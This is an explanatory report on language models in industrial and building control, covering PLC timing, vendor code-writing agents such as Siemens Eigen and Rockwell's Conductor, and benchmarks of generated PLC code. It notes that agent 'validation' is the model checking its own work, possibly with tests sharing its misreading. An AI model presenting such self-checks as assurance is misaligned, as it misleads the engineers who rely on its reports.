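# Language models in industrial and building control systems

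## What is a control loop, and where can a language model enter it?

Industrial and building control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that keep physical quantities, such as the temperature of an office, the level in a water tank or the pressure in a chemical reactor, at the values people want. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office computing. Most of their work runs automatically in short repeating cycles, while a few people monitor it on screens. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are starting to be used in these systems to write programs for factory controllers, answer operators' questions, propose heating and cooling settings and plan tasks for robots. How much damage a wrong answer can do depends heavily on where the model sits in the system and what its output has to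 pass through before a valve or motor moves.

### From a thermostat to a plant

A room thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. A sensor measures the air temperature, say 19 °C. A controller compares the reading with a target of, say, 21 °C, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the radiator valve. The valve opens, the room warms, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle starts again. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same parts in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, and includes breakers, switches and motors as other common actuators.

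A cheap thermostat only switches the heat on and off. Many industrial loops use a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which calculates the actuator command *u* from the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and reading:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains (the *K*s) to the equipment. If the gains are badly chosen, a room can swing between hot and cold even when the setpoint is sensible.

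In a factory the controller is usually a PLC (programmable logic controller), a rugged computer that runs its control program in a fast cycle called the scan. According to AutomationDirect's *PLC scan fundamentals*, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the program on those stored values, writes the outputs, checks itself and begins again. A signal that arrives just after the inputs are read has to wait for the next scan. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* lists a delay from input to output of 12 milliseconds at best, 20 typically and 26 at worst. A machine designer needs the worst-case figure, which only a predictable cycle can provide.

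One control loop can also supply the setpoint for another. In an office, an outer loop might work out how much air a room needs while an inner loop moves the damper until the airflow matches. Large installations use the same arrangement. A DCS (distributed control system) links the controllers and operator screens of one site, such as a refinery, and its supervisory computer sends setpoints to the controllers in the field. SCADA software does similar work for scattered equipment such as pipelines and power grids. In NIST's example, the control centre polls its remote sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds, and local controllers run the process between polls. A BMS (building management system) supervises a building's heating, cooling, ventilation and other services.

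A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, for instance by closing a feed valve when the pressure is too high. Engineers use safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, to specify how dependable such a function must be. Historically, the safety system had no connection to the ordinary control system, so a failure in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate or put both in a single device.

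The usual way to describe these layers is the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. The levels in the table come from *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, a guide by the security training institute SANS. The last column comes from joint guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Typical AI uses, per CISA and ASD's ACSC |
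|---|---|---|
| 0 Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 Local controllers | PLCs | Small predictive models, e.g. to spot local anomalies |
| 2 Local supervisory | Operator screens, SCADA or DCS for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 Site-wide supervisory | Databases of past readings, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
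| 4 Business networks | Office computing at the site | Language models and AI agents for business processes |
| 5 Enterprise networks | Corporate data centres | As level 4 |

Level numbers vary between sources. Nasby (2019), in a workshop handout on SCADA architecture, points out that the true Purdue model stops at level 4. A related standard, ISA-95, numbers the levels differently. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* summary puts sensors and actuators at level 1 and PLCs at level 2, so "level 2" in a sales brochure can mean two things. The same summary gives response times of fractions of a second at level 2, seconds to days at level 3, and days to months at level 4. Critics quoted by SANS argue that cloud connections have made the hierarchy obsolete as a network plan, though SANS still finds it useful for sorting equipment by function. The agencies place language models at levels 4 and 5, typically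 working on data exported from the plant. This is common practice, but some of the experiments below reach the actuators.

### What a language model does, and what it is not

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. The result can be an essay, a PLC program or a line that reads "setpoint: 21.5". An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through other programs, such as querying a database, running a simulation or writing a value to a controller. These connections allow the model's text to affect physical equipment.

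A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, mainly because developers build randomness into the choice of token. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer repeatable but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which an open model received the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The responses differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and a server changes that order according to how many other requests it is handling.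 When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, those digits can determine which one the software picks.

The company rewrote the arithmetic to keep its order fixed, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. An owner who runs a model on their own hardware can therefore get repeatable answers by accepting slower runs. A customer of a cloud service may not have this option. For example, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 model accepts the temperature setting but ignores it, as its documentation warns.

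*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small models at temperature zero and reports that exact repeats of an input produced distinct outputs about 24% of the time for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Slight changes to the input raised these shares to 57% and 27%. The higher figures are probably more representative of a plant, where two sensor readings are seldom identical. However, all four figures count any difference in wording, even if both answers give the same setpoint, and a model that repeats its answer exactly can still be wrong.

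Vendors also sell several older techniques as AI, including three that work on numbers. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast the effect of possible actions, picks the best sequence within set limits, applies the first step and recalculates. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a rule for choosing actions from readings through trial and reward. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when readings depart from their normal pattern.

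Other machine-learning methods have a longer record in real plants than language models, and that record is easily mistaken for evidence about language models. The "autonomous control AI" that Yokogawa (2023) announced for a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant uses reinforcement learning. The system that DeepMind (2018) put in charge of cooling at Google data centres used neural networks to predict, every five minutes, how possible actions would affect energy use, and the local control system verified the chosen actions before applying them. Neither system contains a language model. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason not to extend these results to language models, which lack the boundedness and smoothness that stability analyses of learned controllers rely on. The label "AI" does not show which technology a system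 uses, since the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC counts even ladder logic, the traditional diagram-style programming of PLCs, among AI techniques.

### Two seconds is 200 scans

If a model takes 2 seconds to answer and a PLC scans every 10 milliseconds, the PLC completes 200 scans during one answer. AutomationDirect gives the example of a sorting conveyor that moves at 140 feet a minute and sends 1,000 position pulses per foot. In 2 seconds, the boxes on it travel about 4.7 feet and the conveyor sends more than 4,600 pulses.

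If a control program stopped to wait for the model, it would overrun its cycle, which control software treats as a fault. According to Kollmorgen's *Priority Between Motion and PLC*, the company's motion-control software checks the time at every cycle and, if the motion task has overrun, raises a fatal error and stops the application. Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules* describes a milder response, in which the controller sets a flag and continues, but the application "no longer runs in real time".

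Two seconds is a fair round figure for a language model's response time. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a telecommunications survey, puts typical responses at 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models of 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end processor. Even a 200-millisecond response spans 20 scans. Agents take longer, since one decision may need several calls to the model. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a group of agents controlling two small laboratory heaters took an average of 34 seconds per decision, and times ranged from 10.6 to 72.7 seconds. That study used now-old models, and faster ones will shrink the average. The variation is the harder problem, because a PLC has to finish every cycle on time.

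So the model runs beside the fast loop and leaves its results where the controller can pick them up. Du and Chan write the arrangement as

$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\,\theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

Here *x* stands for the current readings, *κ* for the ordinary control law and *θ* for the values the model supplied at its last successful call, at time *t<sub>k</sub>*. The controller uses fresh readings at every scan but keeps the same *θ* until a new one arrives. If a call fails, the loop keeps running with the old values, so a setpoint chosen for the morning can still apply in the afternoon unless someone has programmed a time limit.

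Whether the delay matters depends on the process. Language models are too slow for fast motion and pressure loops. But a room barely changes temperature in 2 seconds, and DeepMind's cooling system worked at five-minute intervals, so language models are fast enough to choose a building's setpoints, and any objection to using them for that has to be about accuracy.

### Four positions for the model

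In principle, a language model is safest when engineers use it to write the control program before the equipment runs. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the automation company ABB that turns written requirements into graphical control logic. ABB is integrating it into its commercial engineering tools. Whether a mistake in such a program reaches the equipment depends on whatever review, simulation and commissioning tests the engineers carry out. The controller then runs the finished program without the model, so variation between the model's answers no longer matters. Du and Chan rate this as the use with the strongest guarantees, provided someone verifies the program before it reaches the plant. That condition is important because a fault that the tests miss stays in the controller, perhaps for years, until the situation that triggers it comes up.

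A model can also advise an operator. In advisory use, the model recommends and a person decides, so protection against bad recommendations depends on that person's knowledge, time and access to independent readings. An operator who accepts every suggestion unread has effectively handed over control. Du and Chan's scale of roles (design-time, supervisory, planning, in-loop policy) doesn't include advising an operator, which is reasonable in a survey about the stability of loops. But the distinction between advisory and closed-loop use is important to a plant owner. In closed-loop use, the model's output changes settings or equipment without a person approving each change. Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any loop with feedback, including a thermostat's, so a vendor's "closed-loop AI" may mean either.

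The third position is choosing setpoints or schedules without approval. The ordinary controller still does the fast work, and Du and Chan offer a way to reason about what a bad choice can do. They treat the model's value as the ideal value plus an error, *θ* = *θ*\* + *δ*. If the control law responds smoothly to its parameters, with some constant *L*, then the disturbance to the actuator command has a ceiling:

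$$\|\Delta \kappa\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

A loop that tolerates disturbances of size *δ* stays near its target, and the deviation grows with *δ*. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and identify the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The weak point is the size of *δ*, because nothing inside a language model limits how wrong a number it can produce.

A range check outside the model can limit the error in a setpoint. If a BMS accepts only setpoints between 19 and 24 °C, and the ideal value lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 5 °C, whatever the model writes. The building may still waste energy or leave people uncomfortable all day. Range checks also work less well for gains. Du and Chan's *θ* includes both setpoints and gains, but a set of gains can make a loop oscillate even when each gain is within its limits, so letting a model retune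 a controller is riskier than letting it choose a setpoint.

In the fourth position, the model commands the equipment itself. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) studies a model that receives goals, consults past data or forecasting tools, and outputs actuator commands with short rationales. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the command reaches the automation modules through intermediate software services, where an engineer could add a check. The third and fourth positions can be hard to tell apart. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reviews several building experiments, including one in which the model chose a thermostat or fan setting at each time step. A thermostat setting still goes through a working controller, but a fan setting may act on the equipment directly.

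In the heater experiment, the agents set heater power directly, with no inner loop to correct a poor choice. Other agents checked each proposal, but they were also prompts to a language model, so they could miss the same errors. The general design included a fallback to a conservative rule or a human operator, but in the heater trials the software applied the best command available after a fixed number of attempts. In one recorded error, the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and overheated it. In an industrial plant, the remaining protection would be fixed limits in the equipment and the safety instrumented system, if there is one.

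### Simulation, demonstration, pilot, routine use

The evidence for claims about any of these positions varies widely in strength. In a simulation, the model's output acts only on a software copy of the equipment. In a demonstration, the people who built the system run it on real equipment in a laboratory or a staged trial. A pilot is a limited, supervised trial in a working plant or building. In routine use, the owner relies on the system in ordinary operation after the trial has ended.

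The heater study covers the first two grades, simulation and real hardware, and shows how much can change between them. Its simulation paused for a fixed 30 seconds to give the agents time to answer, but the real heaters kept heating. The readings therefore no longer matched what the agents' earlier commands should have produced, and the agents needed more rounds of correction. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the average temperature error was 0.62 in simulation and 1.03 on the hardware. An ordinary PID controller did better in both settings, with errors of 0.21 and 0.76.

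Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning system has reached the top two grades. It controlled the distillation column for almost a year in a field test, which counts as a pilot. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* later described it as a routine part of the plant's operations, though this is a vendor's account of its own product. A grade shows only where a system has run, not how well it performed. Being on sale is not a grade, because a company can sell a product that has run only in simulation.

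## Which AI tools write control programs for factories and plants?

Siemens sells language-model software that writes programs for its factory controllers, and in November 2026 it launched a version for its process-plant control system. The French automation company Schneider Electric has described a similar tool, and its American competitor Rockwell Automation expects to start selling one in early 2027. In each case the model helps write the program but has no part in running it. Siemens and Schneider both say their tools can halve engineering time, at least on some tasks. Neither has published the measurements behind its figures, though the claims may well be true.

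### From chatbot to agent

An engineer writes a PLC program on an ordinary PC, using software from the PLC's maker, such as Siemens' TIA Portal. A TIA Portal project holds the program, a list of the hardware, the network settings and the operator screens (the human-machine interface, or HMI). The engineer loads the finished project onto the controller in a separate step.

Siemens' first language-model product for writing control programs was a chatbot, which went on sale in July 2024 as part of its Industrial Copilot range. devicebase's *Siemens Industrial Copilot for Engineering* (2024) describes it as connecting TIA Portal on the engineer's PC to the customer's own Azure OpenAI service, which Microsoft hosts. The engineer asked for a function in plain words, a GPT model wrote it in SCL, and the engineer could then add it to the project.

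thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, which builds special-purpose machines, was an early customer of Siemens' Industrial Copilot. According to the trade report *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*, its engineers used the copilot for a machine that inspects electric-car batteries, and the company planned to use it at its sites worldwide from 2025. Siemens' 2026 announcements name other customers, so they don't show whether the rollout happened.

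A later preview version of the chatbot, described in Siemens' *Engineering Copilot TIA Standard*, also produced test cases, operator screens and settings for motor drives. Siemens now hosted the model itself and allowed 600 chat requests a month per licence. The Siemens slides *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026) show a program called an orchestrator between the engineer and the models. It passes work to more than one language model and draws on a searchable document store.

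Siemens (2026) launched the Eigen Engineering Agent at the Hannover trade fair in April 2026 and presented it as a move from assistance to "autonomous execution". With the chatbot, the engineer had to ask for a block of code, put it in the project, find the error and ask again. Eigen is meant to go through these steps itself. Siemens' product manager Girish Arunagiri, quoted in Tech Briefs' *Agentic AI Moves from Hype to Reality in Automation Engineering*, compares it to a junior programmer who takes the "grunt work". In Arunagiri's example, a customer changes the naming rules after an engineer has already named more than 100 devices, and the engineer can tell Eigen to rename all the switches instead of opening each one.

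"Autonomous" therefore means that the agent edits a project file without asking for approval at every step, not that it runs a machine without asking.

### One task, step by step

A factory with one conveyor might want to add a second that works with it. *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, from the automation blog Antomatix, gave Eigen almost exactly this task on a small test project with one conveyor. The steps below follow Siemens' own descriptions of how the agent works.

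Eigen starts by connecting to TIA Portal and reading the project's blocks (the program's reusable units), the data they share, the screens and the links between them. This is the main advantage over pasting code into ChatGPT, because the code for a new conveyor has to fit signals and names that already exist. The engineer can also upload documents, such as a description of the process or the company's coding rules. In June 2026, Siemens added electrical design files to the inputs (Siemens, 2026). The agent uses these files to add devices to the project, flag mismatches and create tags, which are named variables that stand for physical inputs and outputs.

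Next, the agent splits the request into smaller jobs. It might plan to reuse the first conveyor's motor block, create tags for the second, write an interlock that stops one belt when the other is blocked, and add a screen. Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* says the agent can also create a new structured project from a plain-language description of a machine "in minutes", a set-up that takes experienced teams days.

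The agent then writes the new blocks in SCL or ladder logic, or adapts old ones. It can add the second conveyor's motor drive to the hardware list, set the drive's parameters and give it a network address, taking the values from a spreadsheet if there is one. It also places buttons and displays on the screen and writes the scripts behind them, such as one that flashes a red border around the motor when it has a fault.

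Siemens says its *Eigen Engineering Agent* can fix compile errors, check code against a style guide and generate tests. According to the launch announcement, the agent also compares its results with the project's requirements and repeats the work until it is ready for an engineer to review.

How much this checking is worth depends on the kind of error. Antomatix planted a fault in the test project to see whether Eigen could find it. The correct line was

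`Run := Start AND NOT Stop;`

and the faulty one was

`Run := Start AND Stop;`

With the faulty line, the motor runs only when the start and stop signals are both on, so pressing stop while the start signal is on would start the motor. The line compiles and would probably pass a style check. A test that turns on the stop signal and checks that the motor halts would expose the error. But if a model has misread the requirements, it can easily write tests with the same misreading, and the code will pass them.

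So when Siemens calls Eigen's output "validated", it means that the agent has checked its own work. Antomatix reports that Siemens does not guarantee that generated PLC code is fully correct in syntax or meaning, and that it tells engineers to check the results. The blog's article sets out ten tasks for Eigen but gives no scores, so it is useful as a guide to what the agent can attempt and says little about how often it succeeds. (A later section covers measured error rates.)

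### Filling in a process plant

Engineering a chemical plant's control system differs from engineering a conveyor line's because much of the work is repetitive. A project can start from spreadsheets listing thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, each with its own settings and alarm limits. Siemens says engineers now copy this data into the control system largely by hand, which can take weeks or months.

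The version of Eigen that Siemens launched in November 2026 does this job for SIMATIC PCS 7, its DCS for industries such as chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. For each item on the list, the agent picks a template from the project's library and creates a control module from it, the logic that handles one device. It names the module using the plant's naming scheme and fills in values such as alarm limits and units. Before the engineer applies anything, the agent compares the modules with the list and the customer's standards, checks the signal addresses and flags missing connections. If the engineer later uploads a revised list, the agent proposes changes only where the data differs.

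Filling in templates from a list looks safer for a language model than writing new logic, since the templates already hold the logic and the model mostly has to choose and copy. It can still choose the wrong template or put a value in the wrong field. Comparing the finished module with the list should catch many of these errors, but it can't catch a mistake in the list itself, such as an alarm limit typed as 80 °C instead of 60 °C. An ordinary script could do much of the same copying if every list used the same columns and names, so the language model is presumably most useful where they differ.

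The agent also answers questions about a plant's existing logic, which may be the more sensitive use. Many plants are decades old and poorly documented, and tracing a single interlock by hand can take hours. One of Siemens' sample questions is how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. If the agent missed a path, an engineer could change a signal without realising that a shutdown depended on it. Siemens says the explanations come from the project's configuration, which should make invented answers less likely, but it gives no error rate.

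The PCS 7 agent works in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant. Engineers review its proposals and decide what goes into production, using the plant's usual testing and approval procedures. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test it, but Siemens doesn't say whether BASF is using it on a real plant project.

### Schneider, Rockwell and ABB

Schneider Electric described its PLC Code Generation Copilot in November 2025. The copilot is part of EcoStruxure Automation Expert, the company's engineering software, and generates, explains and tests PLC code. Schneider argues that general chatbots produce unusable code because they lack information about the hardware. The copilot draws on a library of validated code, the limits of the specific hardware and the customer's earlier applications. Human experts review its output and add their corrections to the library.

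Schneider sums up its approach as "determinism over probability". That fairly describes the finished program, which applies the same logic at every scan, but not the model that wrote it. A good library narrows the model's choices, but the model can still make a wrong one. All that exists is Schneider's own description of the product, which names no customer and describes no trial, so the copilot doesn't qualify for any of the evidence grades.

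Rockwell's tool is further from the market, but Rockwell has shown more of how it works. Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced FactoryTalk Conductor on 21 October as an orchestration platform, software that passes a job between several programs and AI agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* that an engineer types a request and Conductor brings in the tools it needs. At launch these are due to include Studio 5000 Logix Designer, where engineers program Rockwell's PLCs, Logix Echo, which imitates a controller in software, and Emulate3D, which simulates machinery. Generated code could then run on a simulated controller and machine before it reaches real ones. This would be a much better check than a model's review of its own work, provided the simulation includes the situations that cause trouble.

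In early December, Rockwell and the chip company NVIDIA demonstrated Conductor with no cloud connection. A version of NVIDIA's open Nemotron model that Rockwell had trained further for this purpose wrote PLC code on a local computer. Sugue (2026), in *Rockwell & Nvidia unveil offline AI agents for factories*, explains that the agent ran inside OpenShell, software that blocks access to every file, system and network address not on an approved list. It can also log the attempts it blocks. OpenShell enforces these restrictions from outside the agent, so they hold even if the model fails to follow its instructions. Eigen, by contrast, relies on a Siemens cloud service, which some manufacturers will not accept for confidential process data.

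OpenShell limits what the agent can access but does not ensure that the PLC code is right. An agent confined to a single approved file can still write a dangerous program in it. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) notes that the companies gave no results for code quality, safety validation or productivity. The agent is graded as a demonstration and has no named users. Rockwell expects to start selling Conductor in the first quarter of 2027.

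ABB's nearest equivalent is Spec2Control, the system described earlier that the company is building into its commercial tools.

### Can any of them change a running controller?

The functions Siemens lists for its AI agent Eigen are all engineering work on code, tests, screens, drives, hardware and networks. The list doesn't include loading a program onto a live controller. heise's *Siemens AI*, a news report on the launch, says the agent can directly control industrial processes, but Siemens' announcements don't support that. Siemens does describe Eigen as AI that acts "in the physical world", but explains that this means it helps to build machines and factories.

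The vocabulary adds to the confusion because "PLC" can mean either the physical controller or its entry in a project file on the engineer's computer. Siemens' *How generative AI transforms automation engineering* describes a trial at Prism Systems, an American engineering firm, in which the tool produced a block of code and "added" it "to the PLC in the TIA Portal project". Here "PLC" means the entry in the project file. The physical controller keeps running its old program until someone loads the new one.

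Siemens states that the agent in the PCS 7 version is separate from the running plant. Schneider says experts review, validate and deploy the code. EconoTimes finds no sign in the Rockwell demonstration that code goes to a live controller automatically. On the published evidence, a person still loads the program in every case.

For the factory version of Eigen, though, the only evidence that the agent cannot load programs onto controllers is that the function is missing from a list. TIA Portal itself already has this function. An owner who wants a guarantee can ask Siemens whether the agent can trigger a download and which setting prevents it. The protection also depends on how carefully the engineer reads the code before loading it, which the later discussion of safety systems covers.

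### What do the percentages measure?

The vendors express their savings in different ways, so the third column of the table shows each claim converted to a share of working time saved.

| Claim | Work it covers | Time saved, if true | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Eigen, April 2026: 2 to 5 times faster | "AI-powered workflows", compared with manual ones | 50–80% | None given |
| Siemens, Eigen, April 2026: up to 50% more efficient | Automation engineering tasks; no baseline given | Up to 33% or up to 50%, depending on the meaning | None given |
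| Siemens, Eigen for PCS 7, November 2026: around 20–60% | Specific tasks; no baseline given | 20–60% | "Initial estimates" for selected uses |
| Schneider Electric, PLC copilot, November 2025: up to 30–50% | "Development time"; no baseline given | 30–50% | None given |

The second row has two possible values because "50 percent more efficient" is ambiguous. It could mean that engineers produce 50% more in an hour, which cuts the time for a given job by a third, or that the job takes half the time, which doubles their output. Siemens also claims up to 80% higher "solution quality" for Eigen without saying how it measured this. The measure could be faults per block, compliance with a style guide or an engineer's opinion, so the figure means very little.

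The November estimate for PCS 7 is the most careful of the four. Siemens calls it a potential saving and says the result will depend on the project's complexity and scope, the engineers' experience with PCS 7 and how standardised the plant is. It is therefore a forecast, and it does not correct the April figures, which cover different software and work.

Neither company says whether its figures include review and commissioning, which could greatly change the result. For example, a block of code might take four hours to write and another four to review, test and commission. If a tool writes it in one hour, the whole job falls from eight hours to five, a saving of about 38%. If the engineer also needs two extra hours to check code they didn't write, the job takes seven hours and the saving is only about 13%. In both cases, a vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as four times faster at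 writing code. Siemens' two April figures would be consistent if the larger one covered only the agent's part of the work and the smaller one covered the engineer's whole job, but Siemens doesn't say so.

The baseline matters almost as much. Schneider says that at many machine builders as much as 80% of an application stays the same from one project to the next. An experienced engineer copies that part from the last machine, so a tool that saves a lot of time over writing from scratch may save very little over copying. Schneider also says engineers spend most of their time working out what existing code does. If so, tools may save more time by explaining old programs than by writing new ones, though the publicity gives explanation much less attention. In a Siemens example that points the same way, new engineers at a large, unnamed automotive line builder could query the project directly and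 became useful in days rather than weeks.

### What do named customers report?

Prism Systems used the tool to create and modify SCL code and import it into TIA Portal. Siemens says this cut the process "to seconds", but in its longer account of the trial it says only that the work was faster than by hand. Siemens gives no manual time for comparison in either place, and a few seconds can hardly include an engineer reading the code. Ron Knight, Prism's vice president of engineering, expects generative AI to "greatly reduce engineering time", and says developers will still be essential for writing good prompts and for the overall design of the process.

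CASMT, a Chinese company that builds production lines for electric vehicles, offers the most detail. In Siemens' launch announcement, its head of strategy, Kevin Firouzian, says Eigen simplified set-up and sped up debugging "for our EMB (electromechanical braking) line". Siemens' *Automation made easy with AI-assisted engineering* shows that the machine was a scaled-down demonstrator, which condenses the work of 30 to 50 stations into one unit. The team designed and built the first version in under two months, which seems quick for a machine with robots and automatic inspection, and spent a few more weeks on redesigns. Nobody says how long CASMT would have needed without Eigen, or how much of the two months went on software. This report grades the project as a demonstration, on real hardware but not in production.

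The Austrian company ANDRITZ Metals used Eigen to generate and document code and to resolve faults. Its head of engineering processes, Michael Luu, says AI has the potential for "massive gains in productivity" but gives no figure for gains so far. BASF likewise states an ambition for leaner plants in its comments on the PCS 7 agent but gives no test result. No named customer has published a comparison of how long work takes with and without the tool, and neither Siemens nor Schneider cites an outside check of its numbers.

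The better evidence that Eigen is useful comes from sales. In April, Siemens reported pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. In June it gave the same numbers for companies "using" the product, which may just be a rewording. By November it reported customers in more than 30 countries, and more than three times as many paid licences in October as in July. It didn't say how many licences that was, and it's easy to triple a small number. But companies could try the software free for a month before paying, so the growth suggests that a number of engineering teams now use Eigen in their ordinary work, though outsiders can't tell how many hours it saves them.

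## How often is the control code that language models write correct?

A good language model now writes a correct PLC program for most short, self-contained tasks, but succeeds much less often when the program has to coordinate several jobs that share equipment. Two studies tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, without tools or a second attempt. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared its programs for 301 short tasks with reference programs, and 84% gave the same outputs throughout. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant, where GPT-5.5 completed 24.5% of the runs on the hardest tasks, those with several jobs sharing equipment. Neither study used a real machine.

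Other published scores for generated PLC code range from under 10% to 100%, largely because "correct" can refer to four quite different tests.

### Four tests that scores often blur

The easiest test is whether the code compiles, meaning that the engineering software can translate it into a form the controller can run. Compiling catches misspelt names and mismatched data types, but it doesn't test whether the program behaves correctly. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 97% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled, but about one in eight of those behaved wrongly.

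In the second test, someone runs the program with chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. With a PLC, the result can depend on which scans they check. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks was a shift register, a row of four outputs in which each pulse moves every value one position along and puts a new value in the first position. GPT-4o's program copied the values in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four at once. The outputs should have gone from 1111 to 0111 but went to 0000. Two scans later, a reset set everything to zero, so the faulty program's outputs matched the correct ones again. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs from five models, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

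Test cases also cannot reveal errors in parts of a program that they never trigger. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) gave a language model recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs and asked it to reconstruct the program. For 43 of 47 programs, the reconstruction reproduced the recording exactly. But one of them, a pulse generator, matched the original on only 13% of scans when tested with inputs chosen to trigger rarely used behaviour.

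The third test is formal verification. A tool called a model checker translates the program into a mathematical model and checks whether a stated property, such as "these two valves are never open together", holds for every sequence of inputs that model allows. This is much stronger than trying a few sequences, but it covers only the stated properties. "Verified" also doesn't always mean that all of those properties hold. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as a "verified pass" if at least 80% of its properties hold, a threshold taken from earlier work. A program with five properties can therefore pass even if the one it violates is the valve interlock.

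The last test is whether the program is safe on the real machine, with its slow actuators, worn sensors and actual wiring. Kim and colleagues describe a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than usual, the lift goes up without the workpiece. Their simulator can show this error because it models the gripper's response time, but it doesn't model contact forces, and nobody has compared it with measurements from physical equipment.

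### Why PLC code is hard for language models

Models learn to program mainly from public code, and little PLC code is public, partly because manufacturers treat their control programs as trade secrets. Fraunhofer IKS's *MBO-KISS*, a German project on evaluating AI-written control programs, notes that knowledge of the PLC languages is rare among both specialists and language models.

The code that exists is written in incompatible dialects. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, point out that a timer written for Siemens' software will not compile for a Mitsubishi Electric iQ-R controller. Engineers using Mitsubishi's software also declare variables in a separate editor, while a model trained on other code tends to declare them in the program itself. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared dialects using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its code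 compiled for 58% of tasks in the dialect of CODESYS, a programming environment that many vendors use, but for only 15% of tasks from a Siemens function library. The Siemens programs were also longer, so dialect probably explains only part of the gap.

Many engineers draw their programs as function block diagrams, in which lines connect boxes that each do one job. A language model has to describe every box and line as text with matching reference numbers. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a comparison from TU Dresden published in June 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3 on these diagrams and on Structured Text, a typed language. The researchers tried to import each program into CODESYS and measured how many imported successfully, compiled and passed functional tests. The models could write working Structured Text for a wide range of tasks but made more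 mistakes with diagrams, where they had to keep many references consistent. Prompts that included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning clearly improved the compilation and pass rates.

Diagrams are more manageable when the task is narrower. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that ABB's Spec2Control, which assembles diagrams from the company's own library of blocks, got 98.6% of connections right across 65 test cases. That figure is for individual connections, not whole diagrams, and a single wrong connection can disable an interlock.

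Timing errors may be the slowest to improve with better training data. A PLC program keeps values from one scan to the next, so the order of two lines can change what a machine does. One faulty program in Chen and colleagues' tests ran a timer before giving it the latest reading from a motion sensor, so the light came on one scan late. Errors in how outputs were updated caused 27% of the 157 failures, arithmetic and boundary errors 22%, and errors of timing or order 16%. Across eight models, the share of correct programs fell from 87% when the reference version had 20 lines or fewer to 49% when it had more than 80.

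### Manuals, compilers and counterexamples

In 2024 the main problem was getting the code to compile. Haag, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, started with a small open model whose code compiled 7% of the time. The model wrote 15 programs for each task, and a compiler rejected those with errors. The Siemens researchers had no test cases to run, so they used a second language model to judge whether the remaining programs did what the task asked. Training then made the first model more likely to write programs like the accepted ones. After nine rounds, about 70% of its programs compiled.

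Most later systems give the model better information without changing the model itself. In retrieval, software splits the vendor's manuals into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the engineer's request in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use the manual's description of a Mitsubishi timer instead of inferring how it works from a Siemens one.

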